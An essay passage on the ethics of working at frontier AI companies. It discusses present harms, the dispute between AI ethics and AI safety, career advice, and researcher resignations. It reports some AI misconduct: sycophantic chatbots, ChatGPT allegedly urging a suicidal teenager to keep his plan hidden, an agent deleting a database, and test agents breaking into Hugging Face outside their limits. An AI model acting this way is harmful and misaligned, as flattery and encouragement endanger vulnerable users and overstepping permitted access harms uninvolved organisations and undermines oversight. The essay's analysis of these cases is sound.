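However, judging work only by its present effects would excuse people who build dangerous systems that have not yet hurt anyone. If one company trained an extremely dangerous model without releasing it, and another sold teenagers a mediocre chatbot that hurt some of them, only the second would look guilty. A fair judgment also has to count present benefits, which are as certain as present harms. Gebru, Bender and colleagues did not try to count both in their short statement, or to estimate how large each harm was.

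### How firmly AI is the cause

In 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. Carlini (2025), a security researcher at Anthropic, described the case in *Are large language models worth it?*, which is based on a talk he gave to language-model researchers. The lawsuit alleges that when Adam wrote that he wanted someone to discover his plan and stop him, ChatGPT urged him to keep it hidden, and that it later offered to help him write a note. In November, families and users filed seven more lawsuits with similar claims.

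If the messages are genuine, the product behaved terribly, but we can't tell from them whether Adam would have lived without it. We also can't tell from eight lawsuits whether chatbots raise or lower the number of suicides. So many people use ChatGPT that some would have died by suicide whatever it said, and it may have talked others out of it. To find out, researchers would have to compare similar people who did and did not confide in a chatbot. But a company can be at fault for a product that encourages a suicidal child to hide the signs, even if nobody can prove that the child would otherwise have survived.

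OpenAI pointed out that the model responded safely in almost all such conversations. Carlini accepted this but still thought the problem was very important, because even a tiny failure rate matters at that scale. If a million people in crisis turn to a chatbot and it fails one in a thousand, a thousand people get a dangerous answer.

The cause is clearer in an older case. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) cites a 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues of an algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm referred too few Black patients because it used each patient's predicted cost as a measure of how ill they were, and hospitals had been spending less on Black patients than on equally ill white ones. The researchers estimated that correcting this would have raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

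However, the hospital algorithm was not a frontier model, and someone who makes pretraining cheaper at Anthropic had no part in it. The phrase "the harms of AI" covers the work of many people who have little in common. Higher electricity prices are more closely tied to frontier companies. Carlini says some people's power bills have more than doubled, and explains that companies can outbid households because power is a small part of what a data centre costs. The mechanism is plausible, but he doesn't separate the effect of data centres from other reasons for higher bills.

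AI's role in making a sexual deepfake is clear, but people disagree about whether responsibility should lie with the person who typed the request, the firm that ran the app, or the researchers who released the underlying model.

### Do safety researchers share the blame?

Safety researchers developed RLHF, which helped make chatbots pleasant enough to sell. It rewards answers that people like, and people often like hearing that they are right. Carlini recalls a weekend in 2025 when OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that would agree with almost anything, then withdrew it. Constant agreement is particularly dangerous for someone who needs to be contradicted.

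An essay in Undark argues that the people who profit from AI give up far less by warning of a hypothetical catastrophe than by dealing with the harm their products do now. That may be true of some executives, but it does not apply to a safety researcher whose job is to stop a chatbot from encouraging suicide.

That researcher may still be adding to the harm. Suppose a chatbot without safety training gives a dangerous answer in one crisis conversation in ten, and safety training cuts this to one in a thousand. If the safer product attracts 50 times as many people in crisis, the total number of dangerous answers halves, but if it attracts 200 times as many, the total doubles. Whether the researcher made things better depends on how much of that growth the safety training caused.

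So the charge that safety work helps to sell harmful products can be correct, but it doesn't make everyone at the company equally responsible. Someone who taught the model to refuse dangerous requests and someone who designed it to keep teenagers talking may both have increased sales, but it would be strange to blame them equally, because their contributions and purposes are different. For the same reason, a capabilities engineer cannot use a safety colleague's guilt as an excuse.

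### Joseph Redmon stops

Defenders who say that abstaining protects little can point to the computer scientist Joseph Redmon. He created YOLO, short for "You Only Look Once", a program that draws a box around each object in a picture and names it. Redmon and Farhadi reported in *YOLOv3* (2018) that the third version could process a small image in 22 milliseconds, or about 45 images a second, which is fast enough for live video.

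Most of the paper is jokey, but the two researchers end by asking what people will do with such programs. They hoped for harmless uses such as counting zebras in a national park. But they wrote that many people in the field worked at Google and Facebook and that the military paid for much of the rest. According to a footnote, the US Office of Naval Research and Google funded their own paper. They concluded that researchers have "a responsibility to at least consider the harm our work might be doing".

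Redmon announced on 20 February 2020 that he had given up computer vision research. In a tweet quoted in The Decoder's *Well-known AI researcher quits*, he wrote that he had loved the work, but that military uses and the loss of privacy "eventually became impossible to ignore".

Redmon was responding to Roger Grosse, a computer scientist in Toronto. The NeurIPS conference had just asked researchers to describe the wider effects of their work in each paper, and Grosse wanted an example of someone who should withhold a paper because of those effects. Redmon offered himself as an example. According to Synced's *YOLO Creator Joseph Redmon Stopped CV Research Due to Ethical Concerns* (2020), Grosse argued that predicting social effects is difficult and that specialists should do it. Redmon replied that leaving the question to other people because it is hard was "a really bad argument".

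Two months later, another group released *YOLOv4* (2020), which was 10% more accurate and 12% faster than Redmon's last version. Anyone with one ordinary graphics card could train it. By June the newsletter Import AI (2020) was writing about the software's several owners and a fight over the brand name. Redmon's refusal probably didn't delay better object detection for long, if at all.

But he had already published his code, so he was refusing to improve something that anyone could download. A researcher who declines to help build a system that only two or three companies could make has a much better chance of delaying it. Redmon also thought facial recognition would not get built if enough researchers considered its risks, and one person's departure can't test that.

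Some of Redmon's critics suggested something better than carrying on as before. Kevin Zakka, a former Google intern, thought Redmon could have used his standing in the field to raise awareness, though quitting publicly did raise some, since journalists wrote about it. Others suggested that he work only on medical images, which addresses the defenders' own question. If the aim is to reduce harm, the fact that one person can't stop a technology is no reason to keep improving its most dangerous uses.

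### What Carlini asks of researchers

Carlini took a more hopeful view of what researchers can do from inside the field. In his talk he used a grid from *AI Snake Oil*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, that sorts technology by whether it works and whether its use is harmful or benign. Software meant to recognise criminals from their faces is harmful because it doesn't work. Carlini wanted to discuss models that are harmful because they work, and he moved roughly from harms people could already see to more speculative ones.

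| Kind of harm | Carlini's example | Had it happened by late 2025? |
|---|---|---|
| Use of resources | Data centres push up the price of power | Yes, for some customers |
| Accidents | A model deletes a company's main database | Yes |
| Sycophancy | A chatbot goes along with a user's suicidal plans | Yes, according to lawsuits |
| Concentration of power | A developer controls what millions of people read | Early signs |
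| Lost jobs | Employers automate 90% of the work in a profession | Carlini expected it |
| Misuse | Malware searches a victim's files for blackmail material | Yes |
| Misuse for weapons | A model helps an amateur to start a pandemic | No |
| Misalignment | A model consistently acts to cause harm, perhaps killing everyone | No |

Some of these harms do not fit the grid. When a model deletes a database, the harm comes from its failure, but people gave it access to the database only because it usually works. Many harms from capable models similarly involve both failure and capability.

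Carlini compared the people who worry about AI to protesters outside a coal-fired power station. People who live nearby complain about soot, while people from further away warn about the climate. A third group carries signs saying pollution is good for you. He thought the first two groups should work together against those who want to push ahead regardless of the consequences.

He did not ask researchers who work on present harms to switch to future ones, or the reverse. People have different skills, he said, and he had no training in economics, so he would not be writing papers about jobs. He wanted to recruit people who were making models more capable. By his rough count, 80% of the papers at the conference where he spoke were about making language models better. About 20% had something to do with safety if he counted generously, and 10% if he counted more strictly.

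A cryptographer once asked Carlini why he should help with a problem he hadn't created, and Carlini had no great answer. He told the language-model researchers that they couldn't use that excuse, because they had created the problem. He urged them to change their research plans and to write down in advance what evidence would change their minds. For example, someone could support releasing models openly only as long as the models can't easily help anyone make something as harmful as a nuclear weapon.

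This is the best version of the argument that we should ask what reduces harm, because anyone who makes it takes on an obligation. It also makes the distinction between the two kinds of work matter again, since Carlini would have no reason to recruit capabilities researchers if it made no difference which kind they did. He draws the line slightly differently from many people in the AI safety field, counting work on job losses or suicidal users as safety work along with work on superintelligence, but a capabilities researcher who cites present harms as a reason to keep making models stronger is still on the wrong side of it.

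Carlini acknowledged that he would benefit financially if language models succeeded, and said he would not work at Anthropic if he thought they were definitely bad for society overall. Asked whether they were worth it, he said he did not know but thought there was a very good chance that they were. He added that researchers owe the public a better answer than that. He was right by the standard of the fourth premise, which requires a sufficient justification for adding to a serious danger.

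### When a company's own agents do the damage

In 2026, AI companies' own agents got into other organisations' computer systems. The best-known case is the attack on Hugging Face in July, during one of OpenAI's tests. Margaret Mitchell worked at Hugging Face in 2023, when she criticised people who ignored active harms.

The damage required both an advance in capabilities and a failure of safety. A less capable agent could not have broken in, an agent that reliably respected the limits of its test would not have tried, and better containment would have stopped it. Carlini had described the advance in capabilities the year before. CyberGym tests whether models can find known security flaws in about a thousand programs. The best model found about 13% when the benchmark came out, and within months a newer one found 66% when it had 30 attempts at each program. Carlini considered it fair to allow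 repeated attempts when measuring hacking, because an attacker can easily check which one worked.

He had listed this ability under misuse, with human attackers in mind. At Hugging Face, the attackers were a leading company's own AI agents. The victims had no part in the test, and the cause of the harm is much clearer than in a suicide or a rise in electricity prices.

These incidents make it harder to sort AI's dangers into present and future. They hurt real organisations, and they were also small examples of AI systems acting outside the limits people set for them, which people who fear extinction have warned about. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues more generally that the harm AI does now can make other threats to humanity worse. Still, a break-in by software agents is far less serious than human extinction, and people who doubted that AI could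 cause extinction did not have to change their minds because of it.

The incidents give some support to critics who say that safety staff share the blame. Companies test dangerous abilities partly to manage them, so the harm occurred during something that resembles safety work. The incidents give less support to the claim that abstaining is pointless. OpenAI paused some of its work after the incidents and could have done so before them. If nobody at the company had trained agents to hack so well, its testers would have had much less to contain.

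### Do warnings about extinction distract people?

Some critics go further and say that talk of extinction harms the people AI is already hurting, because it takes attention and money away from them. If they are right, an engineer who warns about superintelligence while building it would be doing harm both by building it and by warning about it.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on the public in three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. Some participants saw five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others saw headlines about its immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated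 how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

People who read headlines about existential threats from AI became more inclined to think it could cause a catastrophe. The table shows how these headlines changed their ratings of immediate harms. The last column gives the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted because the researchers tested many hypotheses.

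| Study (2024) | Participants | Rating of immediate harms | Change in points | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | 3,000 in the US | AI's capability, 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| May | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | Likelihood, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| May | the same | Impact, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| June | 4,800 in the US | AI's capability, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| June | the same | Likelihood, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
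| June | the same | Impact, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The only sign of distraction is the fall in perceived impact in May, which narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level and did not recur in June. Judging from the published figures, the June estimate has a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely. In every group, people thought AI was both more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones and more likely to cause them.

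Hoes had no obvious sympathy for extinction warnings. As *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes* points out, she called them "sci-fi doom" when she announced the result. The experiments were limited, since participants read a few headlines once and answered straight away, whereas real coverage goes on for years. A person can also stay worried about deepfakes while a government spends its whole AI budget on something else. For this reason, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulation.

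### Institutions are harder to test

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) divide the distraction claim into four parts. Talk of extinction is supposed to increase hype and investment, let technology executives dominate policy debates, allow companies to steer discussion towards the future, and lead politicians to steer legislation the same way. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for any of these effects. For instance, ChatGPT probably caused both the investment and the fear. In 2024 California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks, the opposite of what we would expect if the distraction claim were true.

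They concede that some distraction is possible, and their political examples come from a short period. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so the examples are worth checking, but the affiliation is not a reason to ignore them.

Silva's evidence about research priorities points the other way. *Whose Safety?* used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences. Safety research grew from about 35 papers (0.5%) in 2020 to about 1,290 (6.4%) in 2025, and overtook research on AI ethics. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Eight of 2,182 safety papers mentioned race.

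Part of the gap between 11% and 78% comes from the definitions. The classifier had to count a paper as ethics if it was mainly about harm to people and groups, and as safety if it was mainly about controlling or securing very capable systems, so ethics papers were bound to mention direct harm more often. The total number of papers also almost tripled over the period, so safety could have overtaken ethics without drawing work away from it.

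The figures still show that most published safety research is not about the harms AI is doing now, so anyone who defends a job at a frontier company by saying that safety work helps the people being hurt should be able to name a project that does. Silva also points out that most companies' frontier safety frameworks specify what to do if a model can help to make biological weapons but set no threshold for racial discrimination, though NVIDIA's and Cohere's are exceptions.

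### The quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety

People who study present harms often call their field AI ethics, and its relations with the AI safety field have been poor. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) found that nearly all the calls for the other side to be quiet came from AI ethics, though he had expected both sides to accuse each other of stealing attention. The safety researchers he talked to hardly ever complained about ethicists' work, only about being told to stop talking about extinction. Häggström says his own sympathies are mostly with AI safety.

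He describes two ways the fields could affect each other. If society has a fixed amount of attention for the dangers of AI, any attention safety gains must come at the expense of ethics. But warnings about extinction might also make people pay more attention to AI's dangers in general, and some of that attention could go to ethics. An early study he cites found that interest in AI ethics and resources for it grew in 2023, after the spring's open letters on extinction. Other events that year, including the spread of ChatGPT, could also explain the growth, so he treats the question as unsettled.

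Häggström thinks it matters more whether the danger of extinction is real. If it isn't, moving the money to present harms makes sense, but if it is, asking safety researchers to keep quiet would be a terrible mistake. He complains that ethicists who dismiss the danger rarely explain what is wrong with the arguments that it is real.

The quarrel has also led to some unfair quoting. Geoffrey Hinton told *Rolling Stone* that he considered superhuman AI a greater danger than biased AI, but added that people were already suffering discrimination, which had to be tackled urgently. Häggström criticises Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres for leaving out the second half of Hinton's sentence in a 2024 paper, and Silva leaves it out too.

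Häggström wants AI ethics and AI safety to join forces against people who would build AI as fast as possible with few rules. Torres doubts that safety researchers would make reliable allies, because they share intellectual roots with the people who want to go faster and may join them once they think alignment is solved. Häggström finds some evidence for this in the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who signed the 2023 statement on extinction and kept racing. Capabilities work by people who warn about AI therefore makes an alliance harder, because ethicists can reasonably ask which side those people are on.

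In their published papers, AI ethics and AI safety researchers mostly ignore each other's field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, had a language model assess 3,555 papers from both fields, and 95.4% did not engage with the tension between them in any substantial way. Only 32 papers were openly hostile, and 59 tried to connect the two fields. But *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) notes that ethicists who want companies to be transparent and safety researchers who study how models work internally are both trying to understand systems that are hard to inspect.

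### Scale and remedies

The main reply to those who would judge work only by its present effects is that extinction would be far worse than anything AI has done so far. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday while AI posed risks today. *Big bang, low bar* replies that the bigger the possible disaster, the less likely it has to be before we should take it seriously. Even a one-in-a-million chance that everyone dies would kill more people on average than an act that certainly kills 1,000.

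Swoboda and colleagues add that humanity would probably get only one chance to deal with a hostile superintelligence. The Raines' lawsuit, by contrast, may lead OpenAI to protect other children.

This reply works only for people who think the danger of extinction is more than negligible. Silva would also object to how it ranks harms, because people with power decide what counts as a catastrophe, and they have rarely counted what happens to Black people. That is a good reason to address harms to Black people without waiting for someone to solve alignment, but it doesn't justify ignoring extinction, which would kill them too.

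The remedies also differ, which matters more for choosing a job. Carlini believes that for now almost any progress on one kind of harm helps with the others, because the world is so far from handling any of them sensibly. His example of a coal-fired power station shows how that could stop being true. A filter on the chimney would spare the neighbours the soot but do almost nothing for the climate. Similarly, labelling synthetic pictures may help the victim of a deepfake, but it would not restrain a superintelligent system. An engineer who believes there is a one-in-ten chance of extinction can't make up for bringing that danger closer by making this year's chatbot less harmful to teenagers.

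Some remedies could do harm of another kind. Carlini gives the example of a rule that every computer chip must report its calculations to a government, so that nobody can secretly train a dangerous model. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone might welcome the rule, but someone who studies how governments already use AI to watch people would see it as a powerful new surveillance tool. Other measures should appeal to both, including outside testing and the legal responsibility for a product's outputs that Gebru, Bender and colleagues asked for in 2023. These would give a company a reason to fix the chatbot it sells now and to think harder before it trains the next one.

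## When is it right to take, keep or leave a job building AI?

Until governments adopt such rules, people have to decide for themselves whether to take, keep or leave a job building AI. Eleven experts gave 80,000 Hours conflicting advice for its 2023 guide. The table sorts their replies by position, though a few are hard to place.

| Position on roles that advance capabilities | Experts | Main reasoning |
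|---|---|---|
| Against by default | 4 | Alignment is behind, and capabilities work uses up the time it needs |
| Open, mostly with conditions | 5 | One person adds little to AI progress but can gain skills or influence, and some safety research advances capabilities anyway |
| Case by case | 2 | The effects point both ways and differ between projects |

One of the four sceptics gave a numerical example of why time matters. Suppose an alignment problem takes 20 years to solve without an AGI to study but 10 years with one, and somebody destroys the world five years after AGI arrives. Researchers can do half the work in those five years, so they need 10 years beforehand to do the other half. If AGI is exactly 10 years away, bringing it forward by a year leaves a twentieth of the problem unsolved.

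This expert made an exception for capabilities work that a careful team does strictly in private, but distrusted teams that promise to stop publishing when it matters. Another sceptic told people who needed a job to find a company that keeps its research closed and doesn't push the frontier. A third thought the most talented people should be the most careful, because when they choose safety over capabilities, they slow capabilities progress and speed up alignment.

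One of the five who were open to these roles argued that safety researchers do much of their good by influencing colleagues and employers, so they should work in many parts of AI. Another cared most about good faith between the leading companies. This expert thought an employee could justify a capabilities job by honestly convincing one company that a rival was 1% less likely to betray it, but that 0.1% might be too little, though nobody could measure such a change. The same expert told people to stay out of capabilities research altogether if they can't judge whether they are helping, as most applicants probably can't.

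Even experts who rejected a general ban advised against some of the jobs that speed AI up most. One who recommended junior technical roles warned against raising money for an AI company or creating excitement about its results, unless the applicant really trusts the company. One of the two who judged case by case told people to avoid work that makes training large models more efficient, however much they would learn, unless it clearly helps alignment or the team is careful about how it uses the results. The same expert told students not to worry, because most student projects never matter much.

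### How the advice became stricter

In its 2023 guide, 80,000 Hours said that advancing AI capabilities was probably harmful overall, but that many capabilities roles, especially junior ones, would do no harm and could do good. It described OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as reasonably inclined towards safety. It warned against a fairly short list of jobs, mainly in marketing, commercialisation, fundraising and making the training of very large models more efficient.

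In its August 2024 update, 80,000 Hours extended the warning to most jobs at the company. It now recommends avoiding research and engineering aimed at more powerful models, as well as product, design, communications, sales, human resources and operations. It still supports safety, security and some governance roles. It guesses that protecting powerful models from theft is useful however irresponsible the company is, and that an operations job can be good if it helps a safety team work with the rest of the organisation.

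The update followed a bad year at OpenAI. The board dismissed Sam Altman for alleged dishonesty, but he returned after employees threatened to leave. Several senior members of the superalignment team, which worked on aligning AI systems much smarter than people, then resigned over a lack of support. OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20% of its computing power but reportedly did not provide it.

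80,000 Hours makes an exception for readers who trust a company's leadership and structures enough to "feel awesome" about it as a force for good. This is a weak filter, because people who trust a company are the most likely to apply there. 80,000 Hours itself warns that employees who praise their company are mostly honest but got their jobs partly because they believe in it. It suggests judging companies by costly actions, such as large investments and corporate deals, rather than by their statements.

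80,000 Hours also has a tie to the industry, which it discloses in a note. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of its largest funder, is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, who owns equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. There is no sign that the tie softened the advice, which became stricter, but someone considering a job at Anthropic has reason to get a second opinion.

### The job board

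Many job-hunters never read the guide. 80,000 Hours also runs a job board, and in 2023 Remmelt Ellen wrote to its staff about some of the listings. According to *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, these listings included IT support at OpenAI and a product manager role at Anthropic that involved quickly building prototypes of new services. The board described its jobs as "handpicked" to help with the world's most pressing problems, and readers could go straight to the application without seeing a warning. 80,000 Hours removed a software engineer listing that Ellen had complained about because the job looked more like capabilities work than it had when first listed.

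80,000 Hours defended the rest because it thought even a non-safety role at a frontier company could be the best next step for some readers. It also pointed to its articles on the risks. That defence fits its 2023 guide much better than the 2024 update, which tells most readers to avoid product jobs.

The dispute resumed in July 2024, when the LessWrong writer Raemon published *80,000 Hours should remove OpenAI from the job board*. Raemon thought OpenAI had been reckless and manipulative, and that a public job board shouldn't send people there because doing good at OpenAI took too much skill and background knowledge. By then the board listed only security and direct safety roles at OpenAI. The person who ran the board replied that a listing was not an endorsement of the employer, and that keeping OpenAI's models from leaking was good for the world even if OpenAI was reckless. 80,000 Hours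 later rewrote the notices beside the listings. A commenter counted 33 Anthropic jobs still on the board.

Another commenter argued that almost anyone who would do good work on OpenAI's safety team already knows the team exists, so listing its openings on a job board mainly suggests approval. The commenter made an exception for security specialists, who might not think of applying to OpenAI.

### Four exceptions, and why few people qualify

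Ben Pace and Lawrence Chan drew their sides at random for a debate. Pace, who had to defend the jobs, described four situations in which someone could join a company that risks human extinction.

The first is a concrete plan to prevent the disaster. Ben compared this to the work of people on the Manhattan Project who made the engineering of the atomic bomb safer. The second is joining a corrupt institution to limit the damage, then resigning publicly when it does something especially bad. The third is using a senior post to tell outsiders what is happening. Ben could imagine supporting a new AI company worth tens of billions of dollars if one of its leaders kept telling the public that the company's technology would kill everyone and that they had to stop it.

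The fourth is holding power just so that someone who opposes the catastrophe has some. Ben hesitated to endorse this, and guessed that it was wrong when extinction was at stake. He said that if half of all Nazis had opposed Nazism but stayed to resist it from inside, they would obviously have made the wrong choice.

Lawrence replied that people who think they are in one of Ben's four situations are usually wrong. He thought few people join with a concrete plan, and most join largely for money or status. So few insiders have limited the damage that people keep citing the same one, Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned from OpenAI in 2024. Lawrence knew of nobody in the third situation, because nobody could build a company that large while saying such things. He added that people who gain power are always tempted to wait for a better moment to use it.

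His reply about the third situation now looks too strong. In September 2026, Hubinger and Amodei both warned the public while holding senior posts at Anthropic, and the company was still able to list on the stock market two months later. Neither asked the public to shut the company down, so their warnings fall well short of Ben's example. But investors will evidently put money into a company whose own staff say its technology might kill everyone.

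Lawrence's general warning still seems right to me. The exceptions are useful mainly because they are specific enough for an applicant to check before accepting an offer. Someone who claims the first exception should be able to describe the plan to a sceptical friend, and someone who claims the second should know what would make them resign and whom they would tell.

The debaters also disagreed about what people would do instead. Ben guessed that the companies employed about 100 safety researchers and 100 policy researchers, and that independent groups could not absorb them all. Most would have to "go home", meaning take an ordinary job at a technology or trading firm. He thought that was often better than adding well-meaning people with weak judgement to the safety field. Lawrence had seen METR and similar groups struggle to hire, largely because the companies pay more. Both could be right,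 since METR may have vacancies that most safety staff at the companies couldn't fill.

### Red lines and friends who can make you quit

Ben thought a few people could give themselves much better incentives. Before joining, they would publish a list of events that would make them resign. They would also choose three outsiders to meet with every three months, and promise to quit if two of the three told them to. If a company refused to hire someone because of this, Ben would take that as a sign that nobody should work there. Lawrence doubted that people would make such commitments or keep them, but he agreed that the idea was worth testing.

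A red line works best when outsiders can see the company cross it. A promise to leave "if the company becomes reckless" may never force a decision, because conditions can get slightly worse every month without any month standing out. When Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause in February 2026, an employee who had publicly promised to resign if that happened would have known it was time to go, while one who had only promised to stay vigilant could have decided that the new policy was more honest.

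The three outsiders deal with a different problem, which is that employees judge their own case. Outsiders don't own the stock or work beside the people a resignation would let down. But they depend on the employee for information, much of it confidential, and if they belong to the safety field they may enjoy having a friend at Anthropic. The employee can also ignore their vote and suffer only embarrassment. A promise to give away any stock earned after a vote to quit would add a financial penalty.

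Savings make all of this easier to stick to. In its 2023 guide, 80,000 Hours suggested saving enough to live on for six to 12 months. Its later advice includes keeping friends whose income doesn't depend on the company's success, and watching for changes to the job. It has heard of companies that suggested other roles to people who had applied for work on reducing catastrophic risks.

### Do pay, equity and colleagues change people's minds?

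Some critics think that nobody can resist the pressure. *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted* argues that employees who hope to influence a frontier company are deluded and should quit. Its evidence is much less certain than its title, because most of it is what people have noticed in their acquaintances.

One expert whom 80,000 Hours consulted had found that people at companies doing capabilities work tend to have or develop the view that alignment will be fairly easy, and guessed that wishful reasoning and conformity were a large part of the cause. But these people may already have been optimists when they were hired. Another expert could easily imagine someone joining to learn skills, making friends with AI researchers and eventually calling the risk overblown, without ever hearing an argument that would have convinced them at the start.

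Pay gives people a reason to stay. According to 80,000 Hours, some employees don't leave as soon as they think they should, and companies often structure pay to reward people for staying at least the first few years. There is firmer evidence that money affects what people say than that it affects what they think. Before May 2024, OpenAI used financial pressure to make departing employees sign agreements not to criticise the company or reveal that the agreements existed. The silence of people who left OpenAI in those years is therefore weak evidence that they were satisfied.

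Some people do turn the money down. Coxon left Anthropic before any of his stock vested. Josh Engels left Google DeepMind's safety team for METR in 2026 after declining offers from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to DNA India's *'AI can kill us all'* (2026). We can't estimate from these cases how many people give in, because those who stay for the money rarely say so.

Samuel Marks's remark that senior employees are the most concerned about extinction is also a problem for the critics. They have probably spent the longest among their colleagues and own the most stock, so if colleagues and stock made people forget the danger, we would expect senior employees to worry least. But pay may affect a different belief. An employee can stay frightened of AI while becoming convinced that it is good that they, in particular, are building it. That second belief keeps them in the job, and a survey about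 extinction risk would not detect it.

Researchers could test this by asking people who have just received offers from frontier companies about the risk and the company's role in it, then asking them again two years later. If those who accepted and those who declined started with similar views, but those who accepted ended up much more favourable to the company than the others, the job would be the most likely explanation.

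### Does safety research need a company's models?

80,000 Hours lists stronger models, more computing power, better information and stronger collaborators among the reasons to do safety research inside a company. Lawrence thought that the only projects that need these advantages are the few that examine the internal numbers of unreleased models or use more computing power than outsiders can get. Even for those projects, he said, a researcher might get access as a contractor or through a government institute.

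The answer depends on the project. One expert pointed out that theory and interpretability research do not especially depend on having the most capable models. Experiments in which AI systems help people judge other AI systems' work depend on them more, because a weak model gives poor help.

Engels is trying to do safety work from outside the AI companies. Free Press Journal's *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* reports that at METR he plans to study where misalignment comes from during training and whether existing safeguards are adequate. The companies hold much of the information he will want. If they give outside evaluators all the access that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised, getting that information will be a much weaker reason to join a company, though it is now one of the best.

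Lawrence also claimed that researchers produce less after joining the companies, and thought Anthropic's interpretability team had got bogged down in large models. He was arguing a side he had drawn at random, and he could not count work that the companies keep private.

### What six resignations changed

Researchers have resigned from AI companies for quite different reasons and with quite different results, though people often mention them as if they had all made the same protest.

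| Who | Left | Main stated reason | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, 2024 | Lost confidence that it would act responsibly | Founded a research group and co-wrote *AI 2027* |
| Jan Leike | OpenAI, May 2024 | Too little support for safety work | OpenAI dissolved the superalignment team |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, February 2026 | Hard to act on one's values; nothing specific | Wide attention online |
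| Zoë Hitzig | OpenAI, February 2026 | Advertising, and ChatGPT's power to manipulate users | Public criticism of a named practice |
| Alex Turner | Google DeepMind, June 2026 | Google's deal with the Pentagon | Press attention to the contract |
| Bilal Chughtai | Google DeepMind, September 2026 | AI progress outrunning alignment | Plans to help others work on catastrophic risks |

The 2024 resignations at OpenAI had the clearest effect on other people's careers. 80,000 Hours responded by advertising fewer OpenAI jobs and rewriting its guide. But OpenAI also dissolved its superalignment team, so the people who resigned in protest at weak support for safety research may have caused the company to do less of it.

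Kokotajlo's case suggests that what someone does after resigning can matter more than the resignation itself. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* credits him with founding the AI Futures Project and co-writing its influential scenario. The seven people who left OpenAI in 2021 had a larger effect by founding Anthropic, although people who think Anthropic made the race worse would not count that effect in favour of resigning.

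Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) described both February resignations within days, which was too early to judge their results. Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, warned that "the world is in peril" but did not say exactly why he was leaving, so nobody can check whether Anthropic has fixed the problem. Hitzig objected in the *New York Times* to OpenAI's advertising plans, which outsiders can follow. Her complaint was about a product people already use, so someone who thinks extinction from AI is a fantasy could have resigned for the same reason.

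Chughtai asked the companies to be more transparent and to coordinate on a slower pace. Many others, including Amodei, were asking for the same thing that week, so it would be hard to trace any later agreement to Chughtai.

### Staying and speaking openly

Turner tried for months to change Google's mind before he left. Free Press Journal's *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* reports that he sent Demis Hassabis a 25-page proposal with contract language and ways to oversee military uses of AI. By Turner's account, experts in military and surveillance law praised the proposal, but it went to senior policy staff and nobody acted on it before Google signed its deal with the Pentagon. Turner persuaded Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to sign a legal brief supporting Anthropic in its own dispute with the Pentagon, but he didn't think Dean used the rest of his influence to stop Google's deal.

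About 600 of Google's nearly 195,000 employees (0.3%) had also signed a petition against classified work, according to *Un inginer de la Google a demisionat din cauza acordului companiei*, a Romanian report by Antena 3. A Google spokesperson said the company had been receptive to Turner's ideas. The contract says that Google's AI is not intended for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, but it gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions about how the AI is used. Turner had good reason to think he had failed, though he had put the problem and a detailed solution in front of the people in charge.

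Employees have sometimes had more success. 80,000 Hours says that current OpenAI staff raised concerns, publicly and privately, about the company's political activities and obtained meaningful clarifications and commitments. It doesn't say what OpenAI promised, so outsiders can't tell how much this achieved.

The clearest demonstration of employees' power is Sam Altman's return to OpenAI in 2023. Staff threatened to leave together, and within days he had his job back. They weren't asking for more safety, but losing them over safety would have hurt the company just as much. If hundreds of employees credibly threatened to resign unless the company met a specific condition, they could stop a training run, which gives them far more influence than one person resigning alone.

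In the discussion of Ellen's essay, a commenter gave several reasons for staying even in a safety job with no real authority. Safety staff can see what the company is doing, leave a written record of warnings, and expose serious wrongdoing. Capabilities researchers may also take the danger more seriously if they eat lunch with someone who worries about it. Ellen agreed that whistleblowing could make safety staff's presence worthwhile, but asked when they would do it. He thought that if they were waiting for clear proof of a risk of extinction, they would act too late. He advised anyone preparing to expose a company to first see a lawyer experienced in protecting whistleblowers.

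An expert who was fairly relaxed about capabilities jobs suggested a gentler version, in which employees spend at least 95% of their working time doing the job well and use some of the rest to question what the company does. The expert's reason was that criticism carries more weight from a strong performer. This is sensible advice for someone on a safety team, but a pretraining researcher who followed it would spend almost all their time on the work they are worried about, and their questioning would have to achieve a great deal to outweigh that.

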